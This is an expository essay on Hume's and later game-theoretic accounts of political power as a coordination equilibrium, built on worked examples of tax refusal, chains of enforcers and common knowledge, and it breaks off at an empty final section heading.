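# Political power as a coordination equilibrium, and how AI could change the expectations it rests on

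## Why the many obey the few: Hume's answer

In every state a small number of people give orders to a much larger number, who usually comply. Political theorists have explained this by force, habit, consent and the benefits of order. Another explanation, which goes back to the Scottish philosopher and historian David Hume (1711–1776), is that most people obey because each expects the others to obey, and because resisting alone would harm them and achieve nothing. Twentieth-century writers, among them the economist Thomas Schelling and the political theorist Russell Hardin, made the idea precise using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The idea now has practical importance because AI systems write, rank and summarise part of what people read about each other.

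### Three opinions, and the motives that depend on them

In *Of the First Principles of Government*, a short essay from the early 1740s, Hume wrote that nothing was more surprising than how easily the few govern the many. The governed always have force on their side because they outnumber their rulers, who have "nothing to support them but opinion". He applied this to despotisms as well as free governments. A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive unarmed subjects like animals, but he still had to lead the soldiers who enforced his rule, his mamluks or praetorian guard, "like men, by their opinion". Even a tyrant therefore cannot rule by force alone, at least as long as his army consists of people, who can refuse orders.

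Hume named three opinions on which government rests. The opinion of public interest is the general sense that government is useful and that the existing one is as advantageous as any other that "could easily be settled". The opinion of right to power is the belief that these particular rulers are entitled to command. Hume traced it largely to age. Nations grow attached to their ancient government, and even to names that are old enough. The opinion of right to property concerns who may rightfully own what. An earlier author, probably the English republican James Harrington, had made property the foundation of all government. Hume thought this went too far, since a government can last for ages while power and property lie in different hands, but he granted that the opinion has great influence. Not everyone has to share these opinions. Hume wrote that the opinion of public interest gives a government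 security when it prevails among the general population or among those who hold the weapons.

Hume called self-interest, fear and affection secondary principles of government, because none of them can create authority where there is none already. By self-interest he meant the hope of particular rewards, such as an office or a pension. A ruler can hand these out only once people accept him as a ruler. Before that, people look for favours to their friends and acquaintances, and a whole nation has no reason to expect them from the same few men. Affection for a wise or virtuous man likewise extends no further than his own circle until he holds a public position. A tyrant by himself can hurt only the few people within reach. To frighten a country he needs other people to carry out his threats, and they must already be obeying him.

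### What people think of the ruler and what they expect of each other

Hume came closest to the modern theory in his remarks on fear. He wrote that whatever power a tyrant has beyond his own strength must rest "either on our own opinion, or on the presumed opinion of others". A subject who believes that the king has a right to rule holds an opinion of his own about the king. Another subject may think the king a fraud but obey because he assumes that his neighbours, the constable and the soldiers will obey. That assumption is a second-order belief, meaning a belief about what other people believe or will do.

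Hume used the word "opinion" both for people's own judgments of a government and for their expectations about what others will do, and his three opinions mix the two. Even the opinion of public interest involves a guess about other people, because whether another government "could easily be settled" depends on whether enough of them would accept it. The same ambiguity appears in *Of the Origin of Government*, where Hume compared two absolute rulers. The sultan was master of any individual's life and fortune but could not impose new taxes, while the king of France could tax at pleasure but would have found it dangerous to attack the lives and fortunes of individuals. Differences in military strength do not explain this pattern. Hume's explanation was that a power founded on opinion cannot overturn other opinions as deeply rooted, which fits whether the sultan's subjects thought new taxes wrong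 or each counted on the rest to resist them.

In one passage of *Of the Original Contract*, Hume explains a usurper's hold on power entirely by second-order beliefs. He observes that even the people who serve the usurper may wish his fall, and that only "their ignorance of each other's intention" keeps him safe.

Modern readers of Hume emphasize different halves of his idea. Sagar's *The State Without Sovereignty* focuses on opinion about the ruler, and specifically on the psychological processes by which the ruled come to believe themselves bound by their superiors' authority. Sabl's *Hume's Politics* focuses on mutual expectation. It treats conventions of authority as the building blocks of Hume's political thought and reads his *History of England* as a study of how such conventions arise, adapt and die. Hume's texts support both readings. In ordinary life the two kinds of opinion usually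 occur together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes to obedience, but an artificial case can hold one of them fixed.

### A tax on a thousand people

Suppose a ruler demands a tax of 2 from each of 1,000 subjects. Anyone who refuses risks a fine of 10 instead of the tax. The ruler's officers can fine at most 100 people, chosen at random from those who refuse. The subjects care only about money, and each chooses without seeing the others' choices. If *r* people refuse, and *r* is at least 100, each refuser has a 100/*r* chance of being fined, so the expected fine is 10 × 100/*r*, or 1,000/*r*. Paying always costs 2, so refusing is cheaper when 1,000/*r* is less than 2, that is, when more than 500 people refuse.

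| People refusing | Chance of a fine for each | Expected fine | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10 | Pay |
| 100 | 100% | 10 | Pay |
| 250 | 40% | 4 | Pay |
| 500 | 20% | 2 | No difference |
| 800 | 12.5% | 1.25 | Refuse |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1 | Refuse |

A subject who expects everyone else to pay would certainly be fined 10 if she refused, because she would be the only one, so she pays. If all the subjects expect each other to pay, the ruler collects 2,000 and never fines anyone. But if a subject expects everyone else to refuse, her expected fine is only 1, so she refuses too. When they all expect refusal, the ruler gets 1,000 in fines from a hundred people and nothing from the other nine hundred.

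Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which each person does best by matching what enough others do. Everyone paying and everyone refusing are both equilibria, meaning that nobody gains by changing their own choice while the others keep theirs. No split in between will last, because with 499 refusers or fewer, each refuser would do better to pay, and with 500 or more, each payer would do better to refuse. The ruler, the officers and the subjects' wishes are the same in both equilibria.

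Force still matters, because it sets the range within which expectations can decide the outcome. If the ruler could fine more than 200 people, refusing would cost more on average than paying the tax, even if everyone refused, so payment would be the only equilibrium. If the fine were smaller than the tax, the ruler would collect nothing. Between these extremes, a ruler who can fine only 100 people deters 1,000 because each of them expects to be the only one refusing.

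Subjects' opinion of the ruler can enter the example as a change in the cost of paying. If loyalty makes payment feel cheaper by 0.5 to every subject, refusing becomes worthwhile only when at least 667 people refuse. If resentment makes it feel more expensive by the same amount, the figure drops to 401. Opinion about the ruler thus moves the threshold, and opinion about the neighbours determines which side of it people believe they are on. Universal payment remains an equilibrium until the resentment is worth more than 8 to each subject, four times the tax, so seeing all thousand people pay would reveal very little about what they thought of their ruler.

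### Conventions, including unwelcome ones

An equilibrium of this sort, one of several possible and sustained because everyone expects everyone else to follow it, is called a convention. The philosopher David Lewis published the standard analysis of conventions in 1969, building on Hume's example of two men who row a boat in time with each other without having made any promises. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still describes Lewis's account as arguably the received view, and illustrates it with greetings. Some groups shake hands, some bow and some kiss on the cheek, and any of these works as long as the group settles on one.

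Lewis's definition is more demanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), a regularity in a recurring situation is a convention when everyone conforms to it, everyone expects everyone else to conform, and everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. Everyone must also prefer that all conform if at least all but one do, and there must be a rival regularity that everyone would prefer all to follow if at least all but one followed it instead. All of this must be common knowledge, which means roughly that everyone knows it and knows that the others know it.

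Universal payment in the tax example does not quite qualify. A subject who pays loses nothing when a single neighbour refuses, since the fine falls on the neighbour, and so has no reason to want that last person to conform. Drivers do have such a reason, because one car on the wrong side of the road endangers everybody. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers, including Robert Sugden and Andrei Marmor, have argued that conventions need not meet this condition. Their looser sense of convention is the one that suits politics.

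Both rowers want the boat to move, and Hume described a convention as a system of actions that tends to public utility. But the thousand taxpayers, leaving aside whatever the tax pays for, would all be better off in the other equilibrium, where the expected loss is 1 instead of 2. They can know this and still go on paying, because mutual expectations can hold people in a pattern that none of them likes.

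Barry (2010), in *David Hume as a Social Theorist*, rejected Hardin's view that Hume derived social order from coordination. On Barry's reading, Hume's conventions of justice solve a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by not cooperating whatever the others do, although everyone would do better if all cooperated than if none did. Large societies need states, on this reading, because only states can solve that problem at that scale. The tax example becomes such a dilemma if there are no fines and the tax buys something worth more than it costs, since each subject would still prefer to keep the 2 and let the others pay. Fines that reach only some of the refusers turn the dilemma into a coordination game. Barry's argument is therefore mainly about why people need a state, and leaves open what keeps a given state's commands in force.

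### How far real taxpayers resemble the example

Economists have found the same structure in much more detailed models. In *Tax Riots*, Bassetto and Phelan (2006) studied a government that taxes the rich to support the poor, cannot see incomes, and can audit only a limited share of households. They first worked out the best possible tax system on the usual assumption that people report honestly when it is in their interest. They then proved that, with enough households, this system has another equilibrium in which every household claims to be poor because it expects the others to do so. As in the tax example, a liar's chance of being audited falls as the number of suspects grows. The best system also redistributes more when more people report low incomes, which makes lying more rewarding.

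Bassetto and Phelan's most elaborate remedy lets poor households raise a "flag", in effect a bet that pays off if other households are lying. Once anyone has flagged, taxes no longer depend on reported income, so households gain nothing by lying. The possibility of a flag is enough to stop households from expecting mass lying. But Bassetto and Phelan conceded that the scheme relies heavily on households being able to anticipate one another's strategies very precisely.

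Taxpayers consider more than the odds of a fine. The nearest thing to a natural test is the British poll tax, a flat charge per head that Margaret Thatcher's government introduced to fund local councils. In *Norms, Enforcement, and Tax Evasion*, Besley, Jensen and Persson assembled figures for 346 councils in England and Wales from 1980 to 2009. Average evasion was just under 3 per cent before the poll tax and jumped to between 10 and 15 per cent in 1990–92. The government abandoned the tax after three years and went back to one based on property. Evasion was still 6.3 per cent in 1993–94, and it declined only gradually afterwards, most slowly in the councils where it had risen highest.

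The slow decline is what one would expect if people take their cue from one another. Besley and colleagues explain it that way, arguing that where most people pay, each additional evader weakens the stigma of evading. The initial jump is harder to interpret. Many people thought the tax unfair, so their opinion of the government had changed along with their expectations about their neighbours, and the episode cannot show what effect expectations would have had alone. The country also did not tip into general refusal. Evasion never passed 50 per cent in any council in any year, and the tax was abolished anyway, which is a reason not to treat the threshold of 500 as an estimate. In *When You Know Your Neighbour Pays Taxes*, Alm, Bloomquist and McKee (2016) used experiments to examine the influence of neighbours more directly. They argue that people are more likely to file and report when they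 believe that others do, and may start to cheat when they believe that others are cheating.

The example separates expectations from the other causes of obedience more cleanly than real life does, but it also shows what someone could do by controlling them. If all thousand subjects believe a rumour that 600 people will refuse, and believe that the others believe it too, each has a reason to refuse, whether or not the rumour was true when it began. The tax would collapse without anyone thinking worse of the ruler. If people kept believing that everyone else was paying, the tax would survive even if they all wanted it gone. Rulers and their opponents have long used parades, censorship and pamphlets to create such impressions. If expectations alone can decide whether people obey or refuse, a technology that shapes the expectations of millions of people at once, and of each of them separately,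 might be used to bring about either.

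## The coordination theory of power and the objections to it

The tax example assumed that the officers would fine whomever the ruler told them to. But officers need a reason to obey like anyone else, and a few dozen of them could easily overpower one man. Hume had made the same point about the sultan's mamluks. Russell Hardin made it part of a general theory of power, which he set out mainly in *One for All* (1995), a book about group conflict, and *Liberalism, Constitutionalism, and Democracy* (1999).

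### Power from resources and power from followers

Hardin traced power to two sources, exchange and coordination. In exchange, a person uses money, land or weapons to reward or threaten others, as an employer or an armed robber does. In coordination, power comes from having many followers. Once many people follow the same leader, others have a reason to join, because the group can protect its members and make life hard for outsiders. The leader can own very little. Resources run down as their owner spends them, but the power of a following grows as people join and disappears once they leave.

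In practice each kind of power helps to produce the other, since a leader with followers can collect taxes and use them to hire more followers. Hardin (1997), in *Economic Theories of the State*, argued that coordination has priority in explaining how states arise, because people exchange little until there is some order. Hume had said much the same about favours and fear.

Applied to government, this becomes what Hardin called a dual coordination theory. Officials coordinate with each other on doing what their offices require, and citizens coordinate on going along with the officials. The argument runs as follows:

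1. An official who expects most other officials to follow the rules does best to follow them too, because anyone who breaks ranks alone will lose his post, or worse.
2. Officials who act together can punish citizens who disobey alone or in small groups.
3. They cannot punish most of the citizens at once.
4. Citizens could therefore defeat them by disobeying together, but each would join in only if she expected enough others to do so, and arranging that is difficult and dangerous.
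5. As long as each citizen expects the rest to obey, obeying is her best choice, whatever she thinks of the government.

It follows that a government can last without the approval of most of its citizens and without the strength to compel them all.

In *Social Yes; Contract No*, Hardin (2014) used the argument against the idea that a constitution is a contract. Hardin pointed out that a third party, usually the state, enforces ordinary contracts, while a constitution has no outside enforcer. Citizens keep to it because switching to new rules would require a great many of them to act together. Hume called this acquiescence, and whether it can ever amount to consent is a separate, moral question. Hardin added that conventions often penalise people who break them, even when no one decides to punish them. A shopkeeper who refuses the national currency, for example, soon has no customers.

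### The chain of enforcers

The claim about officials needs the most explanation because it seems to lead to an endless regress. If the soldier obeys because he fears the sergeant, and the sergeant obeys because he fears the captain, someone at the top must be obeying or commanding for some other reason.

Suppose that the ruler in the tax example has 20 officers, each able to fine five people, and that all 20 dislike the tax. An officer who refuses orders will be hanged if at least ten of the others stay loyal. Each officer therefore obeys if he expects the rest to obey, and can safely refuse if he expects the rest to refuse. The hangmen are officers too, and they do the job because they would be hanged for refusing it. The officers thus keep one another obedient, with no need for a final enforcer above them. Guimaraes (2016) uses this idea in a model where an army sets the rules for dividing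 what people produce. The rules are self-enforcing as long as everyone coordinates on punishing whoever breaks them, including anyone who fails to punish.

The two halves of Hardin's theory are also connected, because each loyal officer raises the number of people who must refuse to pay before refusing is cheaper than paying. Each officer adds five possible fines, and refusing becomes cheaper once there are more than five refusers for each possible fine.

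| Loyal officers | People they can fine | Refusing is cheaper if more than this many refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 500 |
| 10 | 50 | 250 |
| 4 | 20 | 100 |
| 1 | 5 | 25 |

Doubts among the officers therefore make it easier for the taxpayers to refuse. The prospect of mass refusal also gives the officers reason to wonder how long their colleagues will stay. If each officer earns 60, the wage bill is 1,200. The ruler can cover it from the 2,000 he collects when everyone pays, but not from the 1,000 in fines he gets when everyone refuses.

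Pay creates a problem for the ruler as well. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, the economist Roger Myerson (2008) studied leaders who recruit supporters by promising rewards after victory. Once a leader has won, he is tempted not to pay, and supporters who foresee this will not fight for him. In Myerson's model, an absolute leader, whom no third party can judge, can recruit only limited support. A leader can gain more power by organising his supporters into a court that could remove him if he cheated one of them. In *Toward a theory of leadership and state building*, Myerson (2011) treats these expectations between leaders and supporters as the fundamental political laws, on which the enforcement of all other constitutional law may rest.

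### Laws and authority as choices among equilibria

Kaushik Basu, a former chief economist of the World Bank, extended the argument to law in general. In *The republic of beliefs*, he argues that a new law can change behaviour only by changing what people expect each other to do, including what drivers expect of the police and what the police expect of their superiors. Economists usually assume that a law works by changing incentives, as when a fine makes speeding more expensive. Basu objects that this assumes the police and the courts will automatically carry out whatever the statute says. He includes politicians, judges and bureaucrats in the game as players with choices of their own. If everyone, including these officials, ignored a new law, everyone would get exactly what they got before.

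The theory implies that any behaviour a law can bring about was already a possible equilibrium before anyone wrote the law. It also explains a complaint Basu reports from developing economies, that laws often look good on paper but nobody implements them. If each official expects the others to disregard a law, each is safest disregarding it too. But many laws do change behaviour, so the theory also has to explain why people so often coordinate on what a legislature announces.

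Myerson, in *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*, offers an explanation based on a simple game between rival claimants. Suppose two people come across something worth 9. Each can claim it or defer. If only one claims it, that person gets 9 and the other gets nothing. If both claim it, they fight and each loses 1, and if both defer, neither gets anything. In one equilibrium the first person claims and the second defers, and in another they do the reverse. In a third, each claims with a probability of 90 per cent, so they fight 81 per cent of the time and gain nothing on average.

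Both people would benefit from a way to settle which of them should claim. A custom might settle it, or an arbiter whose decision each expects the other to follow. The arbiter then has authority over them without owning a weapon or paying a reward, because the loser expects the winner to claim and would lose 1 by fighting. On this account, political authority is the recognised ability to choose among equilibria. Schelling's idea of a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone, explains how people come to recognise it. The arbiter cannot make people follow every order. If she told both of them to claim, each would do better to disobey. But she could award the prize to her cousin every time, and the other person would still do best to defer.

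### When citizens can restrain a ruler

If expectations can keep a ruler in power, they can also limit what he does with it. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) models the protection of citizens' rights as a coordination problem among the citizens. In the model, a ruler faces two groups of citizens and can violate the rights of either unless both resist.

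Suppose, for illustration, that the victims of a violation lose 3, that each group that resists loses 1, and that resistance succeeds only if both groups take part. When the ruler robs the farmers, they gain by resisting if the merchants will help, since they lose 1 instead of 3. But the merchants have lost nothing yet and would lose 1 by helping. If they think only of the present, they will not help, and the farmers, expecting this, submit. The merchants have a reason to help only if deserting the farmers would leave them without allies later. If the ruler would then take 3 from them every year, starting next year, helping is worthwhile as long as they value each year at more than a quarter of the year before. The ruler can make helping less attractive by giving the merchants a share of what he takes from the farmers.

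Besides foresight, the groups need to agree on what counts as a violation. If the farmers see a new levy as robbery and the merchants see an ordinary tax, the merchants will not join in resisting it, and the farmers, foreseeing this, will not start. Weingast argues that groups have trouble reaching such agreement on their own because their situations differ. Each prefers a definition that suits its own members, although almost any shared definition would protect both groups better than none. A constitution or a pact between elites can supply one.

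Weingast's historical case is the Glorious Revolution of 1688. Charles II had moved against the Whigs, the party most hostile to the Crown, while the Tories supported him. When James II threatened the Tories' positions too, leaders of both parties turned to William of Orange. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 then listed things a monarch must not do, such as raising money without Parliament's consent, so both parties could judge any future king by the same rules. Vanderschraaf (2013) calls this kind of arrangement between rulers and ruled a "governing convention", an implicit contract that enforces itself.

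### Barry's objection: states exist to stop free-riding

Brian Barry's objection that Hume's states solve prisoner's dilemmas has good support in the *Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume wrote that two neighbours may agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand people could hardly do so, because each would try to leave the trouble and expense to the others. He thought governments overcome this problem, and so can build bridges and raise armies. Barry also disputes Hardin's claim that for Hume government arises from convention and slow evolution. He points to a passage in which people see the need for government, assemble, choose magistrates and promise to obey them.

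Even if Barry is right about Hume, a state that makes a thousand people pay for drainage has to punish those who do not pay, and its officers then face the coordination problem among themselves. Hardin had also argued that order, unlike drainage, cannot be free-ridden on once a state has established it, because anyone who goes against it can expect to lose.

The contrast between the two games also weakens when people meet repeatedly. Suppose two people each get 3 a day if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, while someone who cheats a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with nothing. On any single day, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Now suppose that there is a 90 per cent chance of another day after each one, and that each person chooses between always cheating and cooperating until the other cheats. Two cooperators can each expect a total of 30, while a cheat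 who meets a cooperator can expect only 13. Against a cheat, however, cheating yields 10 and cooperating 9. Each person does best to match the other, so the repeated dilemma has become a coordination game. Taylor, in *Introduction to The Possibility of Cooperation*, finds the beginnings of this idea in Hume. He calls Hume's treatment more dynamic than Hobbes's because people weigh future benefits, and notes that Hume also saw that large groups have more trouble cooperating. In large groups it is hard to tell who cheated, which is one reason Hardin agreed with Barry that such groups need law.

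Hume's *History of England* offers more support for Hardin's side. Sabl, in *Hume's Politics*, reads it as the story of two great conventions. The Crown settled who ruled, and Magna Carta became the accepted statement of what a ruler could not do. In an essay for Liberty Matters' *Politics, Method, and Pluralism*, Sabl argues that political order comes first in Hume's account, because people can discover the value of property by experience, but only government can reliably settle disputes about it on a large scale. On this account, liberty depends on a convention of authority "that provides for its own limits". Sabl quotes a 1764 letter in which Hume called the absolute monarchy of France and the direct democracies of some Swiss cantons equally legal, provided custom and authority had established them.

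Barry's dilemma is a bigger problem for the theory in the case of revolt. A taxpayer who refuses along with 600 others saves her own money, but someone who stays at home while a thousand people overthrow a tyrant still enjoys the new freedom. If joining is dangerous and brings no personal benefit, she may stay at home because she expects the others to succeed without her. Expecting a large turnout would then keep people away, and the revolt would not be a coordination game. Whether a given revolt is a coordination game depends on what participants personally gain or suffer, and the theory cannot settle that in advance.

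### The objection from force and unequal interests

Describing power as coordination can make government sound like a mutual convenience. Moe, in *Power and Political Institutions*, complains that the leading economic theories of institutions often mention power but are built on voluntary exchange, so their main question is always whether rational individuals will cooperate. Many institutions serve some people at the expense of others, who cannot escape them.

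Hardin's theory is less exposed to this than theories of mutual benefit, since it allows everyone to coordinate on something that most of them dislike. In Myerson's game, though, where one person gets 9 and the other gets nothing, the theory explains why the loser puts up with the result but not why he is the loser. Wealth and weapons often decide that. Rich people can buy off potential allies of their victims, and armed people can punish resistance so severely that nobody else's choice matters. In the tax example, a ruler able to fine more than 200 people did not need to worry about expectations.

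The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart denied that law was simply a gunman's threat on a larger scale. Andrew Stumpff Morrison, in *Law Is the Command of the Sovereign*, argues that coercion is part of the definition of law. He analyses even contract law as an order to make the defaulting party pay, to send the sheriff for her property if she does not, and to jail her if she resists. But he uses game theory and convention to explain who the sovereign is, describing it as the source of signals to which the population has become locked into conforming. His defence of the coercive view of law therefore relies on coordination to identify whose orders the sheriff will carry out.

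Expectations also make force more effective. Samuel and Zelditch proposed in *Expectations, Shared Awareness, and Power* (1986) that as two people learn what to expect of each other, the same resources produce more compliance, while threats and punishments become rarer. They admitted that they built the theory to fit their own intuitions about power, so the theory is weak evidence. In the tax example, an observer who counted fines while everyone was paying would find none, and would underestimate how much the ruler's ability to punish mattered.

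Using force would require much less coordination if machines did the enforcing. Officers matter in the theory because they can refuse orders, and each has to guess whether the others will refuse. Automated weapons or automatic deductions from bank accounts would make some enforcement possible without that guess. The machines' operators would still have to agree on whose instructions to enter, but there could be far fewer operators than officers.

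### Habit and the belief in right

Most people pay their taxes without working out how many neighbours will do the same, and many think they ought to pay. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, review studies by the psychologist Tom Tyler and others in which people were more likely to comply with rules they believed treated them fairly. Levi (2019) reports that, across history and countries, people have complied more with more trustworthy governments. She finds it less clear whether people who see a government as trustworthy also believe it is legitimate, at least in countries that are democracies or claim to be. The evidence that fair treatment and good performance increase compliance is therefore stronger than the evidence that belief in a government's right to rule does.

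Hart's alternative to the gunman was what he called the internal point of view, in which people treat a rule as a standard for their own conduct and for criticising others. Baurmann (2009), in *The Internal Point of View as a Rational Choice?*, considers this a serious challenge to any explanation of social order. In Hart's account, however, a legal system can exist even if only officials take this attitude and ordinary citizens merely obey.

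Conviction among some officials can be enough to keep all of them obedient. If ten of the ruler's 20 officers would always obey out of duty, none of the other ten could safely refuse, because at least ten loyal men would be there to hang him. All 20 would obey, whatever rumours spread about the other officers' intentions, and even if nobody outside the officer corps believed in the ruler. If ten officers would instead refuse on principle to enforce the tax, an eleventh could join them without risk. The coordination theory works best where committed people are too few to decide the outcome by themselves, and there it is compatible with a good deal of sincere belief. Sabl similarly observes that modern institutions work even though many of the people who benefit from them remain alienated or resentful.

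Habit is harder to separate from expectation, because in quiet times both lead people to do what they did last year. If people learn that their neighbours have stopped obeying, those who obey from habit will carry on for a while, but those who obey because their neighbours do will reconsider at once. The slow fall in tax evasion after the British poll tax could reflect habit, expectation or both.

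### What would count against the theory

A theory with several equilibria can seem to explain anything, because one can always infer after the fact that people obeyed because they expected obedience or revolted because their expectations changed. The problem is worse when people meet repeatedly. Game theorists have proved that if those people care enough about the future, almost any pattern of behaviour can be an equilibrium, so long as it leaves each person better off than the worst the others could inflict.

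The only way to avoid this circularity is to measure expectations before the outcome or to change them deliberately. The theory predicts that if people come to expect more disobedience from others, while their opinion of the ruler and the strength of his forces stay the same, more of them will disobey. If a credible change in expectations had no effect, obedience in that setting would rest on something else. If people became less likely to join a protest after hearing that many others would go, free-riding would be the better explanation. If soldiers kept firing on a crowd after learning that most of their comrades had stopped and that nobody would punish them for stopping, their expectations about other enforcers could not explain their obedience.

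Hadfield and Weingast argue that ordinary people can punish wrongdoing together only if they share a standard for what deserves punishment, and that an institution can provide this standard only if its rules are stable, open, clear and general. If they are right, a secret or constantly changing constitution should not be able to restrain a ruler. A country whose citizens reliably united against abuses that none of them could have identified beforehand would be strong evidence against their argument.

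## Common knowledge: why it matters that everyone sees that everyone sees

Suppose each of the thousand taxpayers finds a letter under her door truthfully saying that all her neighbours would refuse the tax if they expected the rest to refuse. She now knows the others are willing, but she doesn't know whether anyone else got a letter. If nobody did, the others still expect to be refusing alone and will pay, so she pays too. If someone instead read the letter aloud in a packed square, she could watch the others hear it, and they could watch her. She would then also know that her neighbours had learned what she had, which she couldn't know from the private letter.

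### What makes knowledge common

A group has mutual knowledge of a fact if each member knows it. It has common knowledge if each member also knows that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with an old puzzle. Two people at a barbecue, Ann and Ben, have sauce on their faces. Each diner can see every face but their own, so everyone knows that somebody is messy. The cook announces that at least one diner is messy, and that he will keep ringing a bell until the messy ones have wiped their faces. Nobody moves at the first ring, but Ann and Ben both reach for a napkin at the second.

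Ann has worked out that if her own face were clean, Ben would have seen no sauce and would have known at the first ring that he was messy. She could not have reasoned like this without the announcement, because before it she knew that somebody was messy but could not be sure that Ben knew it.

Nobody can think through an endless series of such steps. David Lewis, whose theory of convention depends on common knowledge, argued that nobody has to, because a public event can give people reason to believe all of them at once. For this to happen, everyone must have reason to believe that the event happened, and the event must give everyone reason to believe that the others have reason to believe it too. The event must also give everyone reason to draw the same conclusion, which requires people to share enough background and habits of reasoning to predict each other's inferences. The endless series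 then follows logically, whether or not anyone works it out. Lewis later regretted the term "common knowledge" because his definition doesn't guarantee that what people believe in this way is true.

The game theorist Robert Aumann defined common knowledge mathematically in 1976. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every situation that can be reached from the actual one in any number of steps. Each step goes from one situation to another that some member of the group cannot tell apart from it. The letters do not create common knowledge, as two steps show. A taxpayer with a letter cannot rule out that she is the only one who has it. If she were, a neighbour without a letter could not rule out that everybody was content to pay.

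### The electronic mail game

Even a long exchange of private messages can fail to substitute for a public announcement, as the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed with a game he published in 1989. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) retells the game with two generals, but it fits two opposition leaders just as well.

Ann and Ben each lead a group that might march on the palace. A march succeeds only if the garrison is away and both groups turn up. Each leader gets a payoff of 1 for marching and succeeding, −4 for marching and failing, and 0 for staying at home. There is a 90 per cent chance that the garrison is away, and only Ann finds out whether it is. If it is, her computer sends Ben a message, his computer automatically confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost, so the exchange eventually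 stops.

1. If Ben receives nothing, there is a 92 per cent chance that the garrison is still there, so he stays at home.
2. If Ann sends her message and hears nothing back, either the message or Ben's reply got lost. The message is slightly more likely to have failed (50.3 per cent), because the reply could get lost only if the message had arrived. If the message failed, Ben is at home. Ann would be risking 4 to gain 1 on slightly worse than even odds, so she stays at home too.
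3. If Ben receives the message but no answer to his reply, it is again slightly more likely that his reply got lost. In that case Ann has heard nothing back and is at home, so Ben stays at home.
4. The same reasoning applies to every later message.

Ann and Ben therefore never march, even after a thousand confirmations.

Suppose they switch the confirmations off. Ann sends one message, Ben marches if he gets it, and neither expects a reply. Ann is 99 per cent sure that he has it, so marching is worth 0.95 to her on average. This plan is an equilibrium whenever the chance of losing the message is below one in five. Fewer messages work better because the lack of a reply no longer makes Ann doubt that Ben got hers. An announcement that they hear together would remove the remaining doubt. Even then, both staying at home would still be an equilibrium, because each would stay if they expected the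 other to.

Rubinstein thought the result clashed with common sense, since most people would expect the pair to act after 17 messages, or even two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harvey Lederman traces the paradox to the assumption that each player is certain of the other's rationality. If Ann thinks Ben is sufficiently likely to march against his own interest, a few messages are enough. The game therefore poorly predicts how two friends use email. But Morris (2000), in *Faulty Communication*, extended the result to larger groups whose members meet in public but never all together.

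The difficulty depends on each leader being free to back out. Morris and Shin show that the confirmations would do no harm if Ann and Ben could bind themselves beforehand to march on the first message. Loyalty can also help. If each would also lose 4 by staying at home while the other marched alone, marching would be worthwhile with a 44 per cent chance that the other would march too, rather than 80 per cent. They could then usually march together whatever the pattern of messages, as long as the garrison was very likely to be away. Disciplined organisations and close friends can therefore act together on weaker shared knowledge than a crowd of strangers can.

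### How much certainty is enough

Since people are rarely certain, game theorists use a weaker notion than common knowledge, called common *p*-belief. A fact is common *p*-belief if everyone thinks it at least *p* likely to be true, everyone thinks it at least *p* likely that everyone thinks so, and so on. Ann and Ben will each march only if they think the other is at least 80 per cent likely to march. If it is common 0.8-belief that the garrison is away, marching together is an equilibrium. The single message creates common 0.99-belief once it arrives, but the chain of confirmations never creates even common 0.5-belief, however long it is.

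The figure for the tax example is higher. Suppose a subject thinks that either all the others will refuse or all of them will pay. Refusing costs her 1 on average in the first case and 10 in the second, while paying costs 2 in either case. Refusing is therefore better only if she thinks the probability that the others will all refuse is more than 8/9, or about 89 per cent. She could be that confident after a reading in the square, but not after finding a letter under the door.

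Common *p*-belief is enough when people choose between a few options, such as marching and staying at home, but Morris and Shin show that it can fail when they choose from a continuous range. Suppose two friends want to meet at the same point on a long street, at the open-air end in dry weather and the indoor end in wet weather. One sees the weather, and the other has a forecast that is wrong 1 per cent of the time. Because the forecast can be wrong, each wants the distance between his own dry-day and wet-day spots to be 98 per cent of the distance between the other's. This is possible for both only if the distances are zero, so they go to the same spot whatever the weather. Taxpayers would face the same problem if they wanted to withhold exactly as much tax as their neighbours, and more after worse abuses. Small private errors in judging a situation can also disrupt coordination as much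 as lost messages do, and the models called global games start from this idea.

### Ceremonies, broadcasts and friends

In *Rational Ritual*, the political scientist Michael Chwe (2001) uses common knowledge to explain how ceremonies establish authority, why anthems and ritual speech are repetitive, why the organisers of festivals in the French Revolution favoured circles, and why internet companies and brewers advertise during the Super Bowl. In each case, people learn something about the rest of the audience as well as the message itself. People in a circle can all see each other's faces. Repetition assures each listener that the others have heard the words. Super Bowl viewers know that millions of others are seeing the same advertisement, which matters for a product that people prefer when it is popular.

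A coronation or a military parade can help a ruler in this way even if it changes nobody's opinion of him, because each person in the crowd sees that the others came. Such events also display wealth and weapons, so we can't tell from a successful parade how much of its effect came from the spectators watching each other.

In Chwe's model of revolt, friendships can replace a ceremony. Four people are each willing to revolt if at least three of the four do. Each knows whether her own friends are willing, and who is friends with whom. Suppose first that the friendships form a square: Ada and Cal are each friends with Bea and Dan, and there are no other friendships. Ada knows that she, Bea and Dan are willing, which is enough people for a revolt, but she does not know whether Cal is willing. If Cal were unwilling, Bea would know of only two willing people, herself and Ada, and would stay at home.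 Ada therefore cannot count on Bea, or for the same reason on Dan, so she stays at home. The others reason the same way, and nobody revolts.

If the four friendships are rearranged so that Ada, Bea and Cal are all friends with each other and Dan is friends only with Cal, the first three know that they are all willing, know that they all know it, and can revolt together. Dan knows less and stays at home.

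The contacts that spread news fastest are not always the best for starting a revolt. Acquaintances carry news further because they connect separate circles, but close friends tend to know each other, so they form small groups with their own common knowledge. In Chwe's model, close ties work better when a few participants are enough to make others join, and acquaintances work better when people will join only a large crowd.

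### Regimes that most people privately reject

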